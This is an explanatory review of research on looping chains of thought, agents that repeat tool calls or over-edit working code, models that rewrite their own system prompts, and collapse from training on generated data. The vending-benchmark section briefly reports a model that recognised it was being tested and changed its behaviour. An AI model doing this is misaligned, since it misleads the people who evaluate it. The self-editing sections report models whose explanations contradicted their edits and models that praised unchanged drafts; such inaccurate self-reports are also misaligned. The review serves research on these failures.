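Repeated attempts at a problem can be an efficient search or a waste of tokens. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out which conditions separate the two. They treat a long chain of thought as a series of attempts. After each failure, the model reflects on what it wrote and flags one step as wrong. If $\ell_0$ is the logit of step $a$ after the earlier steps $h$, and the model has flagged that step $n$ times, the new logit is

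$$\ell(a \mid h) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, n(h,a)$$

They prove that, under a simplified model of noisy reflection, the best value of $\eta$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that a flag is right. If flags are right 80% of the time, each one should divide the odds of the step by four.

The benefit depends on how early the model flags a mistake. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with two options at each, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible paths is correct. If the model flags a wrong first step, it rules out half of the paths. If it only flags mistakes from the eleventh step onwards, each flag rules out at most 512 paths, and the model needs at least 1,024 flags to rule out the same half.

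Wolf and colleagues prove in general that when reflection finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options. They also prove that when it finds only late mistakes, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve until the number of attempts is exponentially large. In the integral example, rejecting one substitution after another would be finding only late mistakes, whereas the model's remark about the integral's symmetry identifies a possible cause of all the failures.

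If a model finds its mistake but restarts from a point after it, the new attempt will fail however good the new reasoning is, because it still builds on the wrong step. The proof therefore assumes that the model never restarts from a path it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues examined failed answers to the 2025 AIME problems to see how often real models violate this assumption. The table gives the share of those answers in which the model repeatedly resumed from a rejected starting point.

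| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | Greedy decoding | Nucleus (top-p) sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

These shares cover only failed answers, so they aren't comparable with the looping rates Pipis and colleagues measured across all answers, though size and sampling have the same effect in both. Wolf and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the loops. That is plausible, but they give no looping rate for successful answers, which may also contain loops.

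They also measured progress directly by cutting the 1.5B model's answers about every 1,000 tokens, sampling new continuations from each cut and counting how many were correct. In successful answers, this pass rate generally rose in stages, with some reversals. In failed ones, it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections in the successful answers changed the pass rate little, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it. A correction that lowers the pass rate has led the model away from a promising line of reasoning, so tracking the pass rate may be a way to detect underthinking.

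### Near-solutions as traps

Another account, from physics, explains why a system that will eventually solve a problem can spend a long time close to a wrong answer. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that reason without writing anything. Such a network, for example a looped transformer, stores its current attempt as a list of numbers, called the latent state, and passes it through the same layers repeatedly until the answer stops changing.

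The researchers kept the network and the puzzle fixed, varied the starting state over a grid of 200 by 200 points, and recorded how many passes each start needed. Neighbouring starts needed similar numbers of passes on easy puzzles, but on hard ones a tiny change in the starting state could make the process far longer. Maps of the number of passes showed intricate patterns, which in some models recurred at ever finer scales, as in a fractal.

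Lai and colleagues attribute this to saddle points. A state near a saddle point is drawn in from some directions and pushed away in others, like a ball rolled towards a mountain pass, and it moves slowly in between. Suppose its distance from the saddle point grows by 10% with each iteration. A state that starts 0.01 away takes about 48 iterations to reach a distance of 1, and one that starts 0.0001 away takes about 97, so a small difference in starting position can double the time. States that start close together can also take very different routes but still end at the same solution, a behaviour called transient chaos.

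When the researchers translated the states near saddle points into puzzle answers, they found attempts that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ended in a dead end. The network also switched between candidate answers more often on puzzles where nearby starting points moved further apart.

Lai and colleagues showed where the traps come from by training a small network to solve sets of eight equations with eight unknowns, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the network moved smoothly to a nearby answer, usually a wrong one, and stayed there. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers stopped being stable and became saddle points. Accuracy jumped, but the network also became slower and took long detours because it could now leave wrong answers.

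The paper concludes that slowdowns are an inevitable result of hard problems in modern AI models, a broader claim than its experiments support. One of the networks was a language model with 140 million parameters, but the researchers studied its latent state, not a written chain of thought. Written reasoning differs because sampling adds randomness at every token and the context keeps growing. Each copy of a repeated passage also makes the next more likely, so a verbatim loop can become more stable over time, whereas the state always leaves a saddle point eventually.

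The statistics also leave out permanent stalls. Lai and colleagues excluded cases in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the network's final solution, or more than 1% hit the limit on passes. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesise that near-solutions act as traps in written chains of thought. The seating problem looks like an example, since 240 comes from an argument missing only one thing.

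### A defect or the cost of search

Nobody can know in advance which approach to a hard problem will work, and this is the best argument that slow reasoning is an unavoidable part of search. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually reached the right solution late, after many wrong ones, and did better than the same model without thinking. In Lai and colleagues' training experiment, the fast version of the network settled on wrong answers. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, failed attempts are also necessary, because the model learns from them within the chain. A rule that stopped every long or wavering chain would lose some correct answers.

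The opposing argument is that a good search doesn't keep returning to options it has ruled out, and that some problems don't need a search. Marjanović and colleagues describe a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white. R1 got the answer, three, straight away, but its reasoning then went back several more times to what "half that much" referred to.

Harder problems also provide evidence of a defect. Pipis and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with its student on the divisibility problem. Starting from the same text, QwQ-32B immediately found a mistake that the student repeated. The problem was equally hard for both models, so its difficulty can't explain the student's extra reasoning.

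Length is therefore poor evidence of a defect, much weaker than repeated returns to a rejected idea. Judged by such returns, much of the failed reasoning in small distilled models is defective, since even with sampling the 1.5B model kept returning to rejected starting points in nearly half of its failed answers. The lower rates at 7B and 14B suggest that more capable models waste less of their search this way.

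## Agents that repeat actions or keep revising finished work

An agent can also return to something it has already tried, and each return uses a tool call as well as tokens. Agents work in a cycle. The model reads the task and the history so far and chooses an action, such as running a search or editing a file. A program called the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The model then reads the longer history and chooses again.

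This cycle can become a loop in several ways. An action may change nothing, so the next observation gives the model the same reason to take it again. The harness may delete the record of an action to save space, so the model can't see that it has already tried that action. Or there may be no rule for stopping, so the model can keep working on something it has already finished.

### Losing the record

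Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a missing record on Qwen3-8B using CodeGym, a benchmark of programming problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The agent used greedy decoding and had up to 30 turns per task. When its history exceeded about 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the task and the six latest messages and replaced everything in between with a summary by the same model. A run counted as looping if the agent repeated even one earlier call and got the same result. This happened in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. When the harness summarised at 2,048 tokens instead, the rate was 64.7%.

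To isolate the cause, the researchers rebuilt 300 histories, each ending just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result, and one without it. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The versions differed only in this record, so removing it caused the increase in repetition.

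Losing the record of past actions isn't the only cause of looping, because the agent evidently often has the record and fails to use it. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, close to the 29.0% rate with the full history. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions didn't help much, and 52.0% to 62.7% of those runs still looped.

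The record also seems to influence the agent less as the history grows. The researchers took 150 points where the agent had looped and tested how often it repeated the same call when given shorter or longer histories. It repeated the call 4.9% of the time when the history ended right after the first call, and 16.5% of the time when the history continued to the point of the loop.

### Training on the agent's own recoveries

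Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, takes its examples from the agent's own runs. When the agent repeats a call and gets the same result, the repeated call becomes the rejected action. The chosen action is the next one in that run that differs from it and isn't itself a loop. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the chosen action to the rejected one, given the history just before the repeated call.

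In the run with the grid of servers, for example, the rejected action is the repeated search for an unvisited server, and the chosen action is the agent's later call that marks the server as visited. The method needs no correct answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from failed runs.

The contrast between the two actions helps prevent looping. Training the model only to imitate the chosen actions left 37.7% of runs looping, while training on the pairs reduced the rate to 6.1%. The table shows the results for three model sizes, all with summaries at 4,096 tokens.

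| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 42.9% | 45.1% | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 12.3% | 52.3% | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 38.5% | 37.7% | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, after | 12.9% | 44.8% | 8.8 |

Reinforcement learning can increase or reduce action loops. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, RAGEN, in which reinforcement learning over many turns trapped agents in repetitive reasoning. In their own tests, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 15.0% when combined with a penalty for each looping action.

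### Cause or symptom

The 8B model almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. Before training, its looping runs had failed 85% of the time and its loop-free runs 68%. If the loops had caused the whole 17-point difference, cutting the loop rate by 51 points should have raised success by about 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. Most of this model's loops therefore probably didn't cause its failures. An agent that can't produce a useful next step is likely to repeat itself, and it will usually fail even if something stops the repetition.

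Another experiment supports this reading. It added a blocker that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Counting only the calls that ran, loops occurred in just 5.7% of runs, but the agent still solved only 25.3% of the tasks. It also kept proposing repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker.

The same calculation gives a different result for the 14B model. Its looping runs failed 23 points more often than its loop-free runs, and training cut the loop rate by 31 points, so the expected gain is about 7 points, close to the actual gain of 7.2. The closeness is partly luck, since a success rate measured on 300 tasks has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Training also changed more than the loops, so the gain can't show that loops caused all of the earlier failures. Still, loops probably made the larger model fail some tasks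 it could otherwise have solved.

After training, the agent gave answers sooner. When asked for the next action at 250 points where the untrained 8B model had looped, the untrained model submitted a final answer 3.6% of the time and the trained model did so 24.0% of the time. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs, but the untrained one took 13.0 steps and the trained one 2.7.

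An agent can also avoid loops by doing almost nothing. With a higher learning rate, DeLoop cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of them. Chen and colleagues prove a simple limit of this kind. Suppose an agent can't distinguish repeats from new actions, and each action it takes has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a looping repeat. If it averages at most $\varepsilon$ such repeats per task, then the average number of actions $W$ must satisfy

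$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If a quarter of its actions were repeats, for example, an agent could average 0.1 repeats per task only by averaging at most 0.4 actions. (The proof counts only actions after the first summary, and leaves out plain observations and final answers.)

The standard version of DeLoop shortened the runs and also made looping less common within them. In runs that reached steps six to ten, the share of looping actions in those steps fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. The improvement carried over unevenly to other tasks. A version trained on extra pairs from other environments reduced looping from 22.4% to 1.2% on a web research benchmark, with no loss of accuracy. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it still looped in 83.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% before training.

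### Repeated actions that help

Chen and colleagues counted useful repeats, which return something new, separately from looping ones. Training cut the 8B model's looping repeats from 24.9% of steps to 2.5%, but it also cut useful repeats from 10.6% to 5.8%.

Rules that catch looser kinds of repetition could do more harm. In runs with the full history, calls that nearly duplicated earlier ones and calls that returned information already in the context were both more common on tasks the agent solved than on those it failed. This does not show that such calls help, but a rule that treated all of them as loops would often interrupt successful runs.

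Ending a run as soon as the agent seems stuck has a similar drawback, because some looping runs recover. When the harness did this, the 8B model's success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, though the drop may be partly chance.

### A vending machine over many months

Missing records don't explain every breakdown in long runs. *Vending-Bench*, an early benchmark for such runs by Backlund and Petersson (2025), put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was simple, but performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. Some agents fell into "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear link to when the context window filled up. This is consistent with the CodeGym results, where many runs looped even with the full history.

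Newer models can keep a business going for much longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. A run spans many millions of tokens, and the agent has to deal with adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra first with an average balance of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and the older Claude Opus 5 ($11,182).

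An agent that spent most of the year in a meltdown could hardly have made this much money. But the balances don't show how often these models repeated themselves, and *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

A low score can have different causes. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recognising that it was in a test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

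### Fixing programs that already work

Agents can also waste effort when every action changes something. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked models to repeatedly find and fix bugs in the same program. The programs were C++ submissions to 20 programming contest problems, with 40 submissions per problem, some correct and some not. In each round, the model saw only the current version of the program and no test results. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

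In one condition, the model rewrote the whole file. In the other, it fixed only the most important bug by specifying a passage to replace. The table gives the chance per round, under greedy decoding, that an incorrect program became correct (repair) and that a correct one became incorrect (damage).

| Model and kind of edit | Originally correct: repair | Originally correct: damage | Originally incorrect: repair | Originally incorrect: damage |
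|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one passage | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in all but one case, where Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out incorrect. At a temperature of 0.7, whole-file edits did much less damage (at most 1.6% per round) but repaired less than 1% of incorrect programs per round. Edits to one passage still damaged between 19% and 39% of correct programs per round.

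These rates matter more as the rounds add up. If the repair rate is $\alpha$ and the damage rate is $\beta$, and neither changes, the share of correct programs settles at

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

whatever it was at the start. With the rates from the first row for originally correct programs, the share would fall from 100% to 71% after one round and 27% after five, and would settle at about 17%. Real runs don't follow this exactly, because many reach a version that the model stops changing.

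Others never settle on a final version. In one example, Gemini changed a length in the program from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. It gave a reason both times, but its first explanation supported `l - k + 1`, the version it was removing. The model is given only the current program, so under greedy decoding it always makes the same edit to the same program, and once any version comes back, the cycle can't end.

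Some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. Cycles were longer and much more common when the model edited one passage at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model has one preferred way of writing a program. A full rewrite would produce that version, while a small edit would leave correct code in someone else's style, which the model might then mistake for buggy code.

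### Turning down the urge to edit

The researchers also found a direction in Qwen's internal states that controls how readily it edits. To find it, they averaged the states for programs that the model was at least 90% sure had a bug, and subtracted the average for programs it was at least 90% sure had none. They could add this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's state or subtract it while the model worked.

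Subtracting half of this vector stopped the editing completely. All the correct programs stayed correct, but the model no longer fixed any of the incorrect ones. Normally the model corrected the typo in a short program that printed "Hello, Word!", but with more of the vector subtracted, it declared the text correct. With half of the vector added, the model edited for slightly more rounds, until it tried to replace passages that weren't in the program.

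The vector changed the model's behaviour, which is causal evidence that it affects the tendency to edit, though it doesn't make the model better at recognising bugs. A model that edits less breaks less code but also fixes fewer bugs, so adjusting this tendency can't replace determining whether the program works.

The results come from two small, older models that had no tests and no record of their earlier changes. This is a harsh setting, because a current coding agent can usually run the program and see what it changed before. Continued editing can still cause trouble in stronger models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes bugs that appeared late as iteration continued.

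### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A program is either correct or incorrect, but for some tasks the model must also decide what counts as better, which makes it harder to recognise when the work is finished. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. This changes only the text, not the model's weights.

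Each run started with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared that no further change would help. In one version of the instructions, the model's goal was to make itself better. In another it was to make itself happier, and the third set no goal. Each model had three runs with each version, for a total of 54, and a run normally ended after 20 rounds if the model hadn't stopped sooner.

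| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instructions. The two Claude models always stopped, usually within three rounds, while GPT-4o stopped in 11% of its runs. But the instructions had a large effect on some other models. Grok-4 stopped in all six runs with no goal or the goal of happiness, but in none of the three with the goal of improvement. Across all the models, 15 of 18 runs with no goal ended in a declaration, compared with 7 of 18 runs with the goal of improvement.

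Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to 101 rounds to see whether the model would eventually stop, but it didn't. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, while its wording kept changing. In round 50, the model described its new draft as a "remarkable evolution". The draft had the same eight sections as the one before, with words such as "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

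Gemini 3 Pro got stuck in a different way when it was pursuing happiness. In each round, it gave itself a new persona and criticised the previous one. In one run, it replaced "the Weaver" with "the Gardener" because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, then replaced "the Gardener" with "the Resonator" because gardening felt like a burden. Both earlier personas later came back, forming a semantic loop across whole drafts.

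### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes that models had adopted while trying to improve. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, running on the old prompt, compared the two answers without knowing which was which. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

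| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The audit left out Gemini 3 Pro because its provider no longer offered the model. GPT-5.1's prompt changes tended to make its answers worse, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers GPT-5.1 gave under the old prompt. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first change, when the old prompt was empty. These models made only six later changes in total in these runs, with no clear benefit.

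GPT-4o contradicted itself in all 20 comparisons. A judge choosing at random would do so in about half, so GPT-4o was choosing by position. It might do that because the answers were equally good, but a poor judge might do it even if one were better, so the result doesn't establish that the answers were equal. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit shows whether a model can perceive a difference between its own answers, not whether one is objectively better.

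The audit also doesn't show that the Claude models stopped at the right time. They tested their drafts more thoroughly than the others, with 14 to 18 conversations per round, but a model that stops after one round may have missed a useful change. With only three runs per condition, one different outcome would change a rate by 33 percentage points. GPT-4o dates from mid-2024 and the newest of the six models from late 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what current models would do.

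### What an external test adds

The bug-fixing experiment had tests, but the model couldn't see them. If the harness had run them after each edit and undone any edit that broke a working program, the damage rate would have been zero, as far as the tests could tell, and the share of correct programs could only have risen. Even Gemini's repair rate of 2.3% per round would fix about half of the incorrect programs within 30 rounds if it stayed constant, though it would probably fall because the easiest bugs would be fixed first. The harness could also have stopped once a program passed every test.

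Even without a test, a harness can detect that an agent is repeating itself by storing earlier versions and checking whether one comes back. That would have ended the cycle between `l - k + 1` and `l - k` after two rounds. But it wouldn't have shown which version to keep, so when a cycle alternates between a correct and an incorrect program, the harness could still keep the incorrect one.

A test of something like a system prompt also has to allow for chance, since a new prompt may look better only because answers vary from one attempt to the next. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which the models explained or evaluated their changes and found no mention of this possibility. None of the models reran a test to check for it. If a model adopts a new version after a single winning comparison, it will keep about half of the changes that make no difference. Requiring the new version to win five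 independent comparisons in a row would cut that to about 3%.

The contest programs had an average of 23 tests each, and an edit could pass all of them and still introduce a bug they didn't cover. An agent that stops when its tests pass may therefore stop too early, but its decision to stop doesn't depend on its own opinion of its work.

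## Models trained on their own outputs

If developers train each new model on the previous one's outputs, errors enter the weights and can pass to every later generation, whereas an agent's bad edit affects one program. Some researchers expect this process to make models worse and their outputs more alike, while others expect it to produce ever better models. The outcome depends largely on what data the developers keep and how they choose which outputs to train on.

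### How copying loses variety

In the simplest case, a model is just a list of probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes. Each round, it produces $N$ samples, and the frequencies in those samples become the next model's probabilities. One measure of its diversity is

$$V = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is the chance that two independent draws from the model give different outcomes.

Drawing twice from the new model amounts to picking two of the $N$ samples, with replacement. With probability $1/N$, both picks land on the same sample, so the outcomes match. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability $V_t$. On average, then,

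$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V_t$$

With $N = 100$ samples per round, each round removes 1% of the remaining diversity, so $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, is left after 100 rounds. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01%.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the same formula and stress how narrow it is. It assumes that the samples are independent, that the new model matches their frequencies exactly, that no earlier data is kept and that nobody selects among the samples. Real language models don't match the frequencies exactly, because they also give some probability to sentences that are not in their training data.

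The formula understates the loss of rare outcomes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes and $N = 100$. Each outcome has a 37% chance of not being sampled, so about 37 of them vanish in the first round and cannot return. In that round, $V$ falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the decay of models trained on generated data "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety. The researchers attribute collapse mainly to sampling, but errors also build up because a network can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

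The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model then continued every 64-token block of the training text with 64 tokens of its own, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real text. When later generations saw none of the original data, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When 10% of the original data was mixed into each round, the models got only slightly worse.

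The generated text also became repetitive. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, but the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0 to find out whether repeated phrases were causing the collapse. Later models did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original, so suppressing repeats didn't prevent collapse. The test can't show that repeats are harmless, because such a strong penalty damages the text in other ways. In Hollows' tests, even a penalty of 1.3 invalidated most JSON outputs.

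The experiment also differs from the simple resampling model because it generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Each training set was therefore probably narrower than the distribution of the model that generated it, which would speed up the loss of variety.

### Keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment discarded the original data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to everything that came before. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When new data replaced old, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When the data accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so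 the experiment tests the effect of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

The researchers also replaced the data with purely synthetic sets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so a larger training set doesn't explain the difference. When data was replaced, sampling at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1 made the models deteriorate faster, as expected if narrower samples speed up collapse.

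For linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. If $E_1$ is the first model's error, then after $n$ rounds

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1$$

The noise from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so it adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of $E_1$.

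| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data replaced | 1 | 10 | 100 | Grows forever |
| Data accumulated | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Rare material can disappear even when the average error is bounded. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

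### What the dispute is about now

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing.

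Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on accumulating data to lose some rare material but not become useless. They also point out that complete collapse would be extremely slow. In the resampling model, the number of rounds it takes grows in proportion to the number of samples, $N$, and the world has perhaps a quadrillion tokens of text. This is reassuring only about complete collapse, because an outcome with a probability well below $1/N$ will probably vanish in the first round.

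Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) report a less reassuring result in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their regression setting, ever larger training sets can stop helping when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. This is consistent with the bound on accumulated error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Only some definitions count that as collapse.

The newest theoretical work asks how much fresh human data is enough. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples without labels, which is closer to scraping the web than earlier models were. If $r_t$ is the real share of the batch added in round $t$ and all batches are the same size, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

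$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{r_t}{t} = \infty$$

Any constant share above zero satisfies this. So does a share that shrinks like $1/\log t$, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating models would fail this standard because, without new real data, their error never shrinks to zero.

*Preventing Model Collapse*, a paper from September 2026, seems to disagree. It cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data isn't enough. One possible reason is speed. Turgeman and Tirer prove that their estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate when more than half of each batch is real, and more slowly below that. From their update rule, one can work out that with a constant real share $r$ below one half, the mean squared error falls roughly as $t^{-2r}$. Halving it then takes the following increase in the number of rounds:

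| Real share of each batch | 25% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to halve the error | 4 times as many | 32 times as many | About $10^{15}$ times as many |

With 1% real data, the estimate converges in theory but hardly improves in practice. However, the mean squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its starting value, even with no new real data.

The source of synthetic data matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. A model in such a network can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source.

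The best evidence from real language models covers only one round of training, so it can't show what would happen over ten generations. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages gave no such advantage, and training only on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results. Rephrased pages may have done better than the textbook-style text because they keep much of what people originally wrote.

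### Why imitation can't improve a model

Avoiding collapse is a modest goal, since a loop that merely avoids it may never produce anything better. Zenil and colleagues show why with the standard training loss. If a new model $R$ learns to imitate an old model $Q$, its expected loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The first term is the old model's entropy, which doesn't depend on the new model. The second measures how much the two models differ, and it is zero only when $R = Q$. Perfect training therefore reproduces the old model. Sampling noise will change the new model slightly, but there is no reason to expect the change to be an improvement.

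Selection changes this. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the next model learns to imitate only the accepted answers, its odds of being right become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, each round triples the odds of a correct answer, so a success rate of 30% rises to 56%, then 79%, then 92%. If $s = f$, the verifier is no better than random selection and the success rate doesn't change. If wrong answers pass more often than right ones, it falls.

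A verifier's average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects most wrong ones, but always accepts one mistake. That mistake becomes more common relative to the right answer in every round and eventually dominates, however rare it was at the start. Selection also can't help when the model never produces a right answer, because there are no right answers to select.

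The verifier can be the model itself. The generation-verification gap is how much a model's answers improve when it uses its own judgement to choose among them. In the example, the gap would be 26 percentage points in the first round. It tends to be large when checking is easier than solving, as with a Sudoku grid. It may be close to zero for a half-remembered fact, because a model that doesn't know an episode's title is unlikely to recognise it.

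*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu, ranks verifiers by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own opinion of its work at the bottom. It concludes that demonstrated improvements follow the same order, though this is a reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison. On one benchmark it covers, which tests reusable instructions for agents, human-written instructions raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while model-written ones produced no measurable gain.

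Training can fail even with a good verifier. The same survey describes experiments by Lin in which reinforcement learning rewarded programs for passing an automatic check. Accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was sound, so the failure must have come from the training process.

### When the majority decides

Some training methods do not use an outside verifier. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers an unlabelled problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Majority votes are often more accurate than single answers, so the model can improve without anyone supplying a solution.

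In the selection formula, the majority-vote verifier makes no errors when the most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, it accepts it and rejects every correct one. Suppose a model faces ten problems. On six of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other four, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often. If training makes the model always give the answer it initially gave most often, the results are as follows.

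| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 48% | 60% |
| At least one of eight answers is right | 98% | 60% |

The early gain is real, but it ends once the model's answers to each problem all agree. They then agree even on the four problems the model gets wrong, so its confidence no longer helps identify errors. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites Shafayat and colleagues for the further point that once the right answer has disappeared from a model's samples, even a perfect verifier choosing among them can't recover it.

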